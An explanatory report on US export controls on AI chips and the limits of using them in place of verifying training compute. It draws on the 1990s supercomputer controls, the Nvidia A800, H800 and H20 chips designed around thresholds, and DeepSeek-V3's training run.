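# AI chip export controls as a substitute for verifying how training compute is used

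## What chip controls restrict, and what verification would show

An export control is a rule that forbids sending specified goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the chips used to train large AI models, mainly to keep the best ones out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

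A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Verifying training means gathering evidence that lets an outside party confirm what a run did, or that no forbidden run took place. No government can yet do this reliably in another country. Chip controls partly substitute for verification, on the reasoning that a developer who cannot get the chips cannot carry out the run, whatever its purpose.

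### Why governments act on chips

Training an AI model takes three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of the three to govern, partly because large training runs need so much of it. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew about 350-million-fold over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months, and the most capable general models have tended to be those that used the most.

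The rest of the argument is about chips as physical objects. A leading developer needs thousands or tens of thousands of them working together. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, so it is hard to hide. A chip's holder can stop others from using it, and computing time taken by one user is unavailable to others. Officials can also count chips and compare their rated speeds.

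Data and algorithms lose these advantages once somebody publishes them, because they are easy to copy and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite RSA, an encryption method whose spread the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Trained models are no easier to contain, since anyone who has the weights can share them.

AI chips also come from very few firms. Nvidia, which designs chips, had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in the figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. Foundries manufacture the chips, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Server makers mount the processors in machines,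 commonly eight to a machine, and data-centre operators link thousands of these machines and use them or rent them out. Most AI development runs on rented chips, so the company that buys a chip is often not the one that trains on it.

Governing compute works well for large general-purpose models but poorly for anything that needs little compute. Sastry and colleagues list several weak points in their own case for it. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A narrow model, such as one for military use, may be dangerous at a small scale. Controls give the excluded country a reason to smuggle chips and build its own industry. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there, or whether its machines do AI work at all.

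### How a US control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern chip exports. According to *Steps for Using the EAR*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter's duties depend on five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The exporter must correctly classify the item under the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. The exporter then reads that entry together with the rules for each country to find out whether the shipment needs a licence. If it does, BIS reviews the application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgement.

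The control list is one of several tools. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from a Washington think tank, describes three others: controls on named companies, chiefly through the Entity List; controls on particular end uses; and controls on services, which require Americans to get a licence before helping China produce advanced chips, even if no US goods are involved. Licensing can also depend on who owns the buyer. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement for advanced chips also covers subsidiaries elsewhere if the parent company is headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country (a US list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea).

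TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only exports from the United States would miss most of them. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Chipmakers everywhere rely on American tools and design software, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can still need a US licence. BIS rewrote much of the regime in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope of this rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

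Duties that depend on the user or the use also depend on what the seller knew. The regulations define "knowledge" broadly, to include "an awareness of a high probability" as well as positive knowledge, in the wording reproduced by the law-firm blog GW Thompson Law. Lawyers writing for NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, call high probability "an equal alternative to actual knowledge". A seller therefore cannot escape these duties by ignoring obvious signs that a buyer is a front. But the standard covers only one party's awareness at one moment. The November 2026 rule on rented chips, for instance, applies when the exporter knows of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. If there were no signs to notice, the exporter had no duty under that rule to apply for a licence, however the chips are later used.

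### From a chip's rating to the size of a training run

The control list sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally matches the speed on a datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts.

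Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the SXM version of the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and Nvidia (2024) notes on its datasheet that speeds are half as high without it. The US rule uses the speed without sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. The rating is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The main threshold on the control list is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's rating.

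TPP measures speed at a theoretical peak, whereas analysts measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One follows from the other only with further facts:

FLOP = number of chips × (TPP ÷ bit length) × 10¹² × utilisation × seconds

Training on 10,000 H100s at 16 bits for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would use about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip has a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, and the estimate assumes 40% utilisation, meaning that the run achieves 40% of that peak. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,500 chips over the same 90 days, or the original 10,000 for more than nine months. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported that threshold as an initial definition of a high-risk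 model.

An analyst who knows only the number and type of chips can calculate the maximum compute they could deliver. At 100% utilisation, those 10,000 H100s could perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 16 bits, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 8 bits. Whether the maximum exceeds the threshold therefore depends on the numerical precision used, which outsiders can't see. Nor can the analyst infer what the chips were used for. The 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example could be one large training run, 31 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, or only inference for paying customers. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that inference took 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

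### Five questions about chips and training runs

Five questions separate what officials learn through a chip control from what they would learn through verification.

| Question | What an export control tells officials | What verification would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist? | How many an exporter applied to ship | How many the country holds, including old stock and domestic chips |
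| Where are they? | The declared destination | Where they are now |
| Who uses them? | The declared buyer, and sometimes the declared remote users | Who has used them since delivery |
| What do they run? | Nothing directly; officials infer it from the buyer and its promises | Whether the work was training or inference, and of what kind |
| Did a run break a limit? | Nothing directly; officials infer it from the supply of chips | The size or content of the run, compared with an agreed limit |

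Heim and Egan made a similar comparison in a December 2023 comment to BIS. They wrote that a chip control restricts the first country chips are shipped to but not later redistribution, and restricts who uses them only at the initial sale. They found that it does not control what the chips are used for and cannot be adjusted once the chips have been exported. They favoured more oversight of rented computing partly for that reason, because a cloud provider can see how much each customer uses and can cut off access.

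The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since asked exporters for more information. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters who want case-by-case review of a sale to China to state the chips' performance and have an independent American laboratory confirm it. They must also describe how the buyer will screen its customers, and name any remote users from China and seven other places. This gives BIS information about the chips' number, location and users, but most of it describes the situation before export, and the rest is commitments about the future. The laboratory's confirmation of a chip's speed is not evidence of what the chip later runs.

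Legal duties continue after the sale. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule covers later transfers and some changes of use. But a duty to seek a licence does not itself produce evidence, so officials depend on a report or an investigation to learn of a change.

Officials have to infer what the chips run and whether a run broke a limit. They infer that a country with few advanced chips cannot have carried out a very large run. This is sound if the chip count is right and developers do not learn to do much more with the same number of chips, but either condition can fail. CSIS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading open model in May 2024, reportedly after training it on Nvidia A100 chips that it had stockpiled before the first controls took effect. No later rule on sales could affect those chips. There is also no agreed limit for a run to break, since the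 chip rules restrict hardware and do not cap the FLOP that a foreign developer may use.

### Why controls take the place of verification

No treaty limits the size of training runs or gives one country's inspectors the right to enter another's data centres. Even with that right, inspectors would lack a proven method for checking how compute is used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges that outsiders could verify the amount and rough location of compute now or in the near future. It is much less sure that hardware could attest to the computation itself in a way that rival states could trust. Expert estimates for such hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

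A government can impose export controls without the target country's consent and without waiting for allies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral body for controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, has a founding document that rules out measures against any particular state. It adds items to its control lists by consensus of its members, which include Russia, and adding an item can take up to three years, according to CSIS. By contrast, the rule BIS filed in November 2026 took effect three days later.

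An American official told Reuters after the October 2022 controls that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, but CSIS finds that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Controls also give a party no way to demonstrate that it is keeping to the rules, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board counts among the main functions of verification. The January 2026 licence conditions cover chip speed, American supply and the buyer's security procedures, but do not include evidence that a developer's past training runs were harmless.

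Chip controls are only partly a substitute for verification, because verification would not serve all of their aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first chip rules by China's military modernisation and its "military-civil fusion" strategy of joining civilian and military development. Verification might serve that aim if it could show that chips were not being used for military work. It would not serve the aim that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, stated in December 2023, when she said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and "No way are we going to let them catch up." The January 2026 rule relaxed the policy on some sales, but Bureau of Industry and Security officials still based it on the need to maintain American technological superiority, and limited shipments of each product to China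 and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. Even if inspectors could certify every Chinese training run as safe, civilian and within an agreed limit, a government intent on keeping its lead would still have a reason to withhold the chips.

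## The 1990s precedent: controls on high-performance computers

Before the United States controlled exports of AI chips, it controlled exports of whole computers. A computer that could forecast the weather could also simulate a nuclear blast, and no one could tell from its speed which job a foreign owner intended. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), Senate testimony by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists both among the jobs run on computers rated at about 21,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Commerce Department began using MTOPS in 1991 to decide which computers needed an export licence. MTOPS describes a theoretical peak, as does the TPP rating that now applies to chips.

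GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress. Between 1998 and 2004, it repeatedly examined what American officials could learn about a computer after it left the country.

### Safeguard plans and country tiers

For some sensitive sales, Commerce granted a licence only if the buyer accepted a Security Safeguard Plan. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) explains that the exporter submitted the plan and the buyer signed it, agreeing to put in place the safeguards Commerce required. Sometimes the importing country's export authorities also certified the plan. Other licence conditions barred the buyer from passing the computer on without permission and required the exporter to verify that it was delivered and installed.

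A plan of this kind could set rules for how the buyer ran the machine, which a limit on speed could not do, but somebody still had to check that the buyer followed them. Commerce officials told GAO that this was ultimately the exporter's job, and Johnson testified that the government made only limited efforts to monitor compliance. An exporter that also installed and serviced the machine could be well placed to watch the customer, but any exporter that reported a violation risked losing the customer.

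The controls also depended on there being few suppliers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market and had to follow US rules. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, two mainly in machines of about 20,000 MTOPS and above. Foreign officials told GAO that Japan had controls similar to the American ones.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the rules and sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, and exports to it needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exports to these countries needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users, and above 2,000 MTOPS for military users or those linked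 to weapons proliferation. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, faced a virtual embargo.

The government issued 395 computer licences in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. For machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a customer in tier 3 was civilian. GAO pointed out that this was particularly hard in China, because the information needed to identify civilian customers was sometimes available only to the US government. Suppliers soon misjudged customers or ignored the requirement. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory received 17 computers illegally, and in July 1998 IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and was fined the maximum, $8.5 million.

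### Visits after shipment

Congress responded by imposing two new duties in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. Exporters had to notify Commerce before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian user in a tier 3 country, and the sale needed a licence if any reviewing agency objected within ten days. Commerce also had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a tier 3 country from that date, whether or not the export had needed a licence.

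The advance notices let officials use what they knew about buyers. By March 1999 exporters had submitted 938 notices. The agencies allowed 828 of these sales and required licence applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of the applications, denied 6 and returned the other 79 without action, which in effect blocked those exports. Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received such computers without a licence. In some cases the exporter cancelled its application and shipped machines of less than 2,000 MTOPS instead.

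In the first year after the act, exporters sent 390 computers to tier 3 countries, and American officials completed on-site checks of 104 of them, or 27%. They checked 42 of 82 computers in Israel, 21 of 33 in Russia and 20 of 29 in India, but only one of the 191 in China, which had received almost half the total.

China had refused all such visits until June 1998, when its trade ministry reached a non-binding arrangement with Commerce. Citing sovereignty, it still refused checks on the 105 computers that had arrived between the act and the arrangement. Another 82 arrived after the arrangement but without the Chinese end-user certificate needed for a check, because US rules did not require exporters to obtain one until February 1999. Requests to check the remaining three were pending.

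The arrangement gave American officials little control over the checks. According to Johnson, China treated each request for a check as non-binding and decided when it would take place, if at all. A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American embassy staff could attend only if invited. China would not allow checks more than six months after a computer arrived, so after that a buyer could change how the computer was used without risking a check.

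Commerce complained to GAO that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible, because computers were getting faster and cheaper and more of them would exceed 2,000 MTOPS. GAO was unconvinced, because Commerce could not name another check that it had missed for lack of staff or say when the task would become unmanageable. Later developments supported Commerce's prediction that more computers would exceed the threshold. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the fastest mass-market microprocessor was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS by August 2000, so a computer with just one of these processors exceeded the threshold for visits that Congress had set less than three years earlier.

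### What a visit could establish

The Commerce Department usually sent two agents to a country or group of countries for two or three weeks. Its guidelines required them to record each computer's serial number and location, determine whether its use matched the stated purpose, and find out who had remote access and why. If possible, they were also to check whether anyone had upgraded it. Security that seemed too strict for a commercial site was a warning sign, as was any hint of military ownership or weapons work.

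Several of these questions are about use, but agents answered them by looking around and talking to the owner. A "favourable" result meant that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of the export. All 104 checks completed in the first year were favourable. Another check, still unfinished when GAO reported, revealed that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Visits could therefore reveal that a computer had gone to the wrong place or owner.

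Visits "as traditionally conducted" could not show what a computer had been calculating. Energy Department officials told GAO that an owner could easily conceal this. Johnson said that inspectors could in principle find out by reviewing data inside the computer, but that this would be costly and intrusive and would need expert analysis.

GAO's later review, *Export Controls* (2004), covered all goods with both civilian and military uses, not only computers. It counted 428 visits against 7,680 licences for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, or about 6%. In 62 cases, agents recorded a favourable result without seeing the item. GAO also contacted 25 companies that had received visits. Nine said officials had not asked about or tried to verify their compliance with the licence conditions, and only five had a copy of those conditions.

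About two-thirds of the agents who answered GAO's survey did say that compliance was easy to assess for a group of goods that included digital computers. This is probably because many conditions covered things an agent could see or ask about. For example, Commerce's standard conditions limited who could have access to an item and banned connecting it to a wide-area network. But checking those conditions would not show which programs the owner had run. Commerce also told GAO that a check was valid only for one point in time and could not guarantee proper use afterwards.

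| Safeguard | What it could establish | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Notice or licence application | The declared buyer and purpose | The exporter's information, and what agencies already knew |
| Delivery and installation report | That the computer reached the buyer | The exporter |
| Visit | Where the computer was that day, and any visible sign of misuse | Permission from the host government |
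| Safeguard plan | Whether the buyer followed agreed rules of use | The buyer's consent, and somebody to monitor it |
| Review of data inside the computer | What the computer had been doing | Full access, experts and money |

GAO describes one successful check on use, though it concerned chipmaking tools. In February 2003, engineers from the Commerce and Defense departments spent a day learning about the tools covered by a single licence and how to tell whether the buyer was using them as agreed. They then inspected the equipment on site in China and concluded that the company had complied. Licences for such tools can also set a physical limit, such as the size of the features on the chips they make. A general-purpose computer has no comparable physical sign of how it is being used, because its owner can run a different program without altering the machine.

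### How the threshold rose

While Commerce struggled to visit computers, the White House kept raising the speed at which they needed a licence. These are the limits for tier 3 countries, in MTOPS:

| Date of change | Civilian users | Military users |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
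| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years. Dates from 1999 on are when the president announced each change. The military limits announced in July 1999 and February 2000 took effect about six months later. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records the final increase, from 85,000 to 190,000.

The administration based these limits on what computer makers were about to sell. In August 2000 it expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so it set the limit at 28,000. It argued that nobody could control a product that sold in such volumes. The 1996 limits rested on a similar argument. In a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of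 7,000 would be by 1997. They thought that trying to control slower machines would burden the industry and discredit the controls.

GAO objected that the Stanford study offered no empirical evidence for this. It also found in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. In 1999 it accepted that computing power was becoming easier to get. But it could not judge whether the machines were beyond control, because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

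Market conditions also didn't measure military risk. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report justifying the new limit addressed 22 of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found the justification for the January 2001 increase inadequate.

### Why clustering defeated the limit

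Clustering means connecting many ordinary computers so that they work together. The export rules rated each machine separately, so a buyer could legally import any number of machines rated below the limit and connect them after delivery.

In autumn 2000, for example, manufacturers expected to sell a four-processor computer of about 24,000 MTOPS, which was below the new limit of 28,000. A cluster of three would deliver less than their combined 72,000 MTOPS because the machines lose time distributing work and exchanging results, but even half that total would exceed the limit. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department had already reported in May 1999 that people were building clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed this in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false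 sense of security".

Clustering also added little to the cost of the computers, 10 to 30% by Livermore's estimate, and the necessary software was widely available. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that people in China and India had the skills to build clusters. They said running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they could not stop countries of concern from assembling more computing power than the rules allowed them to buy in one machine.

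GAO collected 12 ideas for repairing the system. One was to rate each computer at the highest speed its owner could reach by adding processors, but owners could still cluster the upgraded machines. Another was to control the networking equipment that connects a cluster, but factories around the world already made it. A third was to tag exported computers and monitor them remotely, similar to how some current proposals would check the location of AI chips. Government experts told GAO that this would need the user's cooperation, that a user left alone with the device could tamper with it unnoticed, and that remote monitoring could not show what a computer was being used for.

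The government largely left processors and other components out of the controls. In 2000 an exporter could send processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS directly to civilian users in China and Russia. Today's rules set the limit on the chip itself, which closes off the simplest route to a powerful cluster. Buyers can still combine many chips that fall below the limit.

Support for the visits faded too. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that members of both houses of Congress had introduced bills to repeal the 1998 act's notice, licensing and visit requirements.

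Traditional supercomputers with specialised processors could solve some problems that could not be divided among the machines in a cluster, and a Defense Department official still wanted to deny them to countries of concern. Industry experts put the world market for them at about 300 a year, few enough that a government could still plausibly negotiate a safeguard plan for each sale and send specialists to check it. It could not do this for mass-market processors and computers, which manufacturers expected to produce in tens of thousands a month.

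## Performance limits and the chips designed to fit under them

Unlike the computer limits of the 1990s, the chip rules of October 2022 took account of how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Under entry 3A090 of the control list, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- Its peak speed multiplied by the bit length, a measure that BIS later refined into TPP, was 4,800 or more.
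- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions.

Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and exchanges data at exactly 600 GB/s. Multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992, so the chip only just met both conditions. The newer H100 exceeded them easily. BIS reviewed most export license applications under a presumption of denial.

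The data rate matters because the chips in a large training run constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and a chip with a slow link sits idle until the data arrives. The rule therefore exempted fast chips that were hard to combine, such as graphics cards for games.

### The A800 and H800

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by changing one feature. It made the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 GB/s, and the H800, an H100 with its link slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both kept all the processing speed that counted towards the limit. The H800's rating was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

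The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023, writing that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It did not name the A800 or H800, but they fit the description. A slower link between chips delays training only when the chips have to wait for data, and skilled engineers can arrange the work so that the chips seldom wait. BIS said it learned of such problems from press reports, public comments and intelligence agencies. Exporters did not have to apply for a licence to sell unrestricted chips, so the control itself provided little evidence of how well those chips trained models.

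### The 2023 test and the H20

The 2023 rule dropped the data rate from the test, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, defined as TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, so its new test restricted chips with a performance density of 5.92 or more once their TPP reached 1,600. If a designer divided an H100, with a TPP of 15,832, into four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit, but its density would still be about 19 because its area would shrink in proportion. To get below the density threshold, the designer would have to get much less performance from each square millimetre of silicon.

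| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporters could send data-centre chips in the lower tier to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first. Some gaming chips above 4,800 also qualified. The notice gave BIS a chance to assess a sale, but exporters had to file it only before the first shipment of an order, and nobody had to file one when the chips were transferred within China.

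Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the lower tier. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Dividing that by about 814 square millimetres, the area of the H100's silicon, gives a density of 2.9. The H20 is therefore just below the TPP limit of 2,400 in one line of the table and below the density limit of 3.2 in the other. Nvidia kept the full 900 GB/s link, which the rule no longer restricted, and gave the chip faster memory than the H100's.

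The ratings below are for the SXM versions, which are built for servers. The A100 and A800 figures are for the models with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Chip | TPP | Link between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence required since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence required since 2022 |
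| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No licence generally required until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Licence required since launch; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### A limit on clusters

The 2022 rules also limited how buyers could combine chips. An exporter needed a licence to send even a less powerful chip to China if it knew the buyer would use it in a "supercomputer". BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

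This rule addressed the clustering problem of the 1990s, but it depended on what the exporter knew about the buyer's plans. By spring 2025 three Chinese companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. IFP, a Washington think tank that wanted BIS to block the sale, calculated that about 2,700 H20s at one site would count as a supercomputer. To stay within the rule, the buyers would have to spread the order over almost 500 sites. IFP thought this unlikely because AI developers gain so much from putting chips together.

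IFP also pointed to Hunyuan-Large, a model Tencent had already published and, its own reports suggested, might have trained on H20s. IFP estimated that training it on a cluster below the limit would have taken at least four months. This is reasonable ground for suspicion, but it is circumstantial because Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 sales to China needed a licence because of the risk that buyers would use the chips in supercomputers. Officials could act on that risk without establishing how any existing cluster had been used.

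### The control on high-bandwidth memory

None of these tests measured how fast a chip could read its own memory. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory itself. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explained that this memory provides the capacity and speed that advanced AI models need. The control covers memory stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, and exporters had to comply by 31 December.

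The rule targeted Chinese chipmakers, who needed foreign memory for their own processors. It did not stop Nvidia from selling finished chips with the same kind of memory, so the H20 remained legal. IFP proposed either restricting data-centre chips that contained controlled memory or adding memory bandwidth to the tests for chips. BIS's January 2026 policy uses memory bandwidth to decide which licence applications qualify for case-by-case review.

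The memory control also came too late to stop the Chinese company Huawei from stockpiling. According to IFP, news of the control leaked almost six months before BIS adopted it, and Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply of memory. Memory makers lost future sales to China, but Huawei could still use what it had bought.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to pass the 2022 test. An outsider can calculate the size of the training run from DeepSeek's figures.

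The model has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, a word or piece of a word. This design is called a mixture of experts because the model sends each token to a few specialised groups of weights. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to run the model, and four to work out how its weights should change. The total is therefore:

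FLOP = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Zhao and colleagues give a figure of 250 billion operations per token, measured on passages of 4,096 tokens. The rule of thumb gives a slightly lower figure, 222 billion, because it omits some of the work of comparing tokens with one another. Using Zhao and colleagues' figure, the total is 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek says the whole job took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). That is about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The chips could have performed about 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time at their peak 16-bit speed, so the two estimates imply a utilisation of 33 to 37%. DeepSeek did much of the work at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so its actual utilisation was probably lower.

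The figures are plausible and agree with each other, but they all come from DeepSeek. A developer that wanted to conceal a larger run could publish an equally consistent set. Even if DeepSeek's figures are accurate, the run used about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that would have triggered a report under the revoked 2023 executive order.

DeepSeek valued the GPU-hours at $2 each, which gives a cost of $5.576 million. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a researcher's commentary, points out that DeepSeek counted only the official training run, excluding earlier research and the experiments it used to choose the model's design, algorithms and data. An hourly rate also doesn't show what the company spent on staff or how much money it needed to acquire the chips.

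DeepSeek may also have had far more chips than it used for this run. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, an investment firm, and the two used them for trading, running models, research and training. If the estimate is right, the published run used about 4% of the chips, and someone who knew only about the run would have greatly underestimated how many DeepSeek had access to.

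### Engineering around the slow link

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek designed both their model and its training around the H800's limited bandwidth between chips. During training, they avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits each layer of a model across several chips, because those chips then have to exchange large amounts of data at every layer. They instead placed successive layers on different chips and distributed the model's experts among machines. They also restricted each token to experts on at most four machines, which reduced traffic over the slower network between machines.

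The engineers also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate on one batch of data while exchanging results from another, but moving the data occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. DeepSeek also needed people who could write and test this software. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other AI laboratories had done this sort of optimisation well. The slow link evidently reduced performance and made more work for DeepSeek, but it did not keep the company from training a leading model.

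### Why slow training chips still help with training

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor choice for the kind of training that produced DeepSeek-V3. It does much better at inference, where a model writes an answer one token at a time and the chip has to read weights and stored context from memory for each token. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory speed often limits this work more than arithmetic does. IFP put the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, close to the difference in their memory bandwidth. The advantage would shrink or disappear in tasks that need more arithmetic, such as reading a long prompt.

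Developers also use inference to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take much of the computing time. Developers also have models write synthetic data, such as worked solutions, for training later models. A company could use H20s for these jobs and keep its faster chips for updating the weights.

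The rules of 2022 and 2023 predate most of this shift. Even for DeepSeek-V3, only about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours of training came after the main run and an extension for longer texts. IFP argued in 2025 that inference had since become critical to developing the best models. If so, a test based mainly on arithmetic speed can leave out chips that contribute a lot to training. Officials who knew that a cluster was running inference also could not tell from that alone whether it was serving customers or producing training data.

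### Better algorithms and distillation

Developers can also get more capability from the same amount of compute. *DeepSeek v3*, the programmer Willison's notes on the release, compares the model with Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta had released five months earlier. Meta trained on a similar amount of text but used 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's model appeared to be stronger. Much of the saving came from DeepSeek's mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, while Meta's model uses all of them. The comparison reflects two companies' design choices, so it does not show how fast algorithms improve in general.

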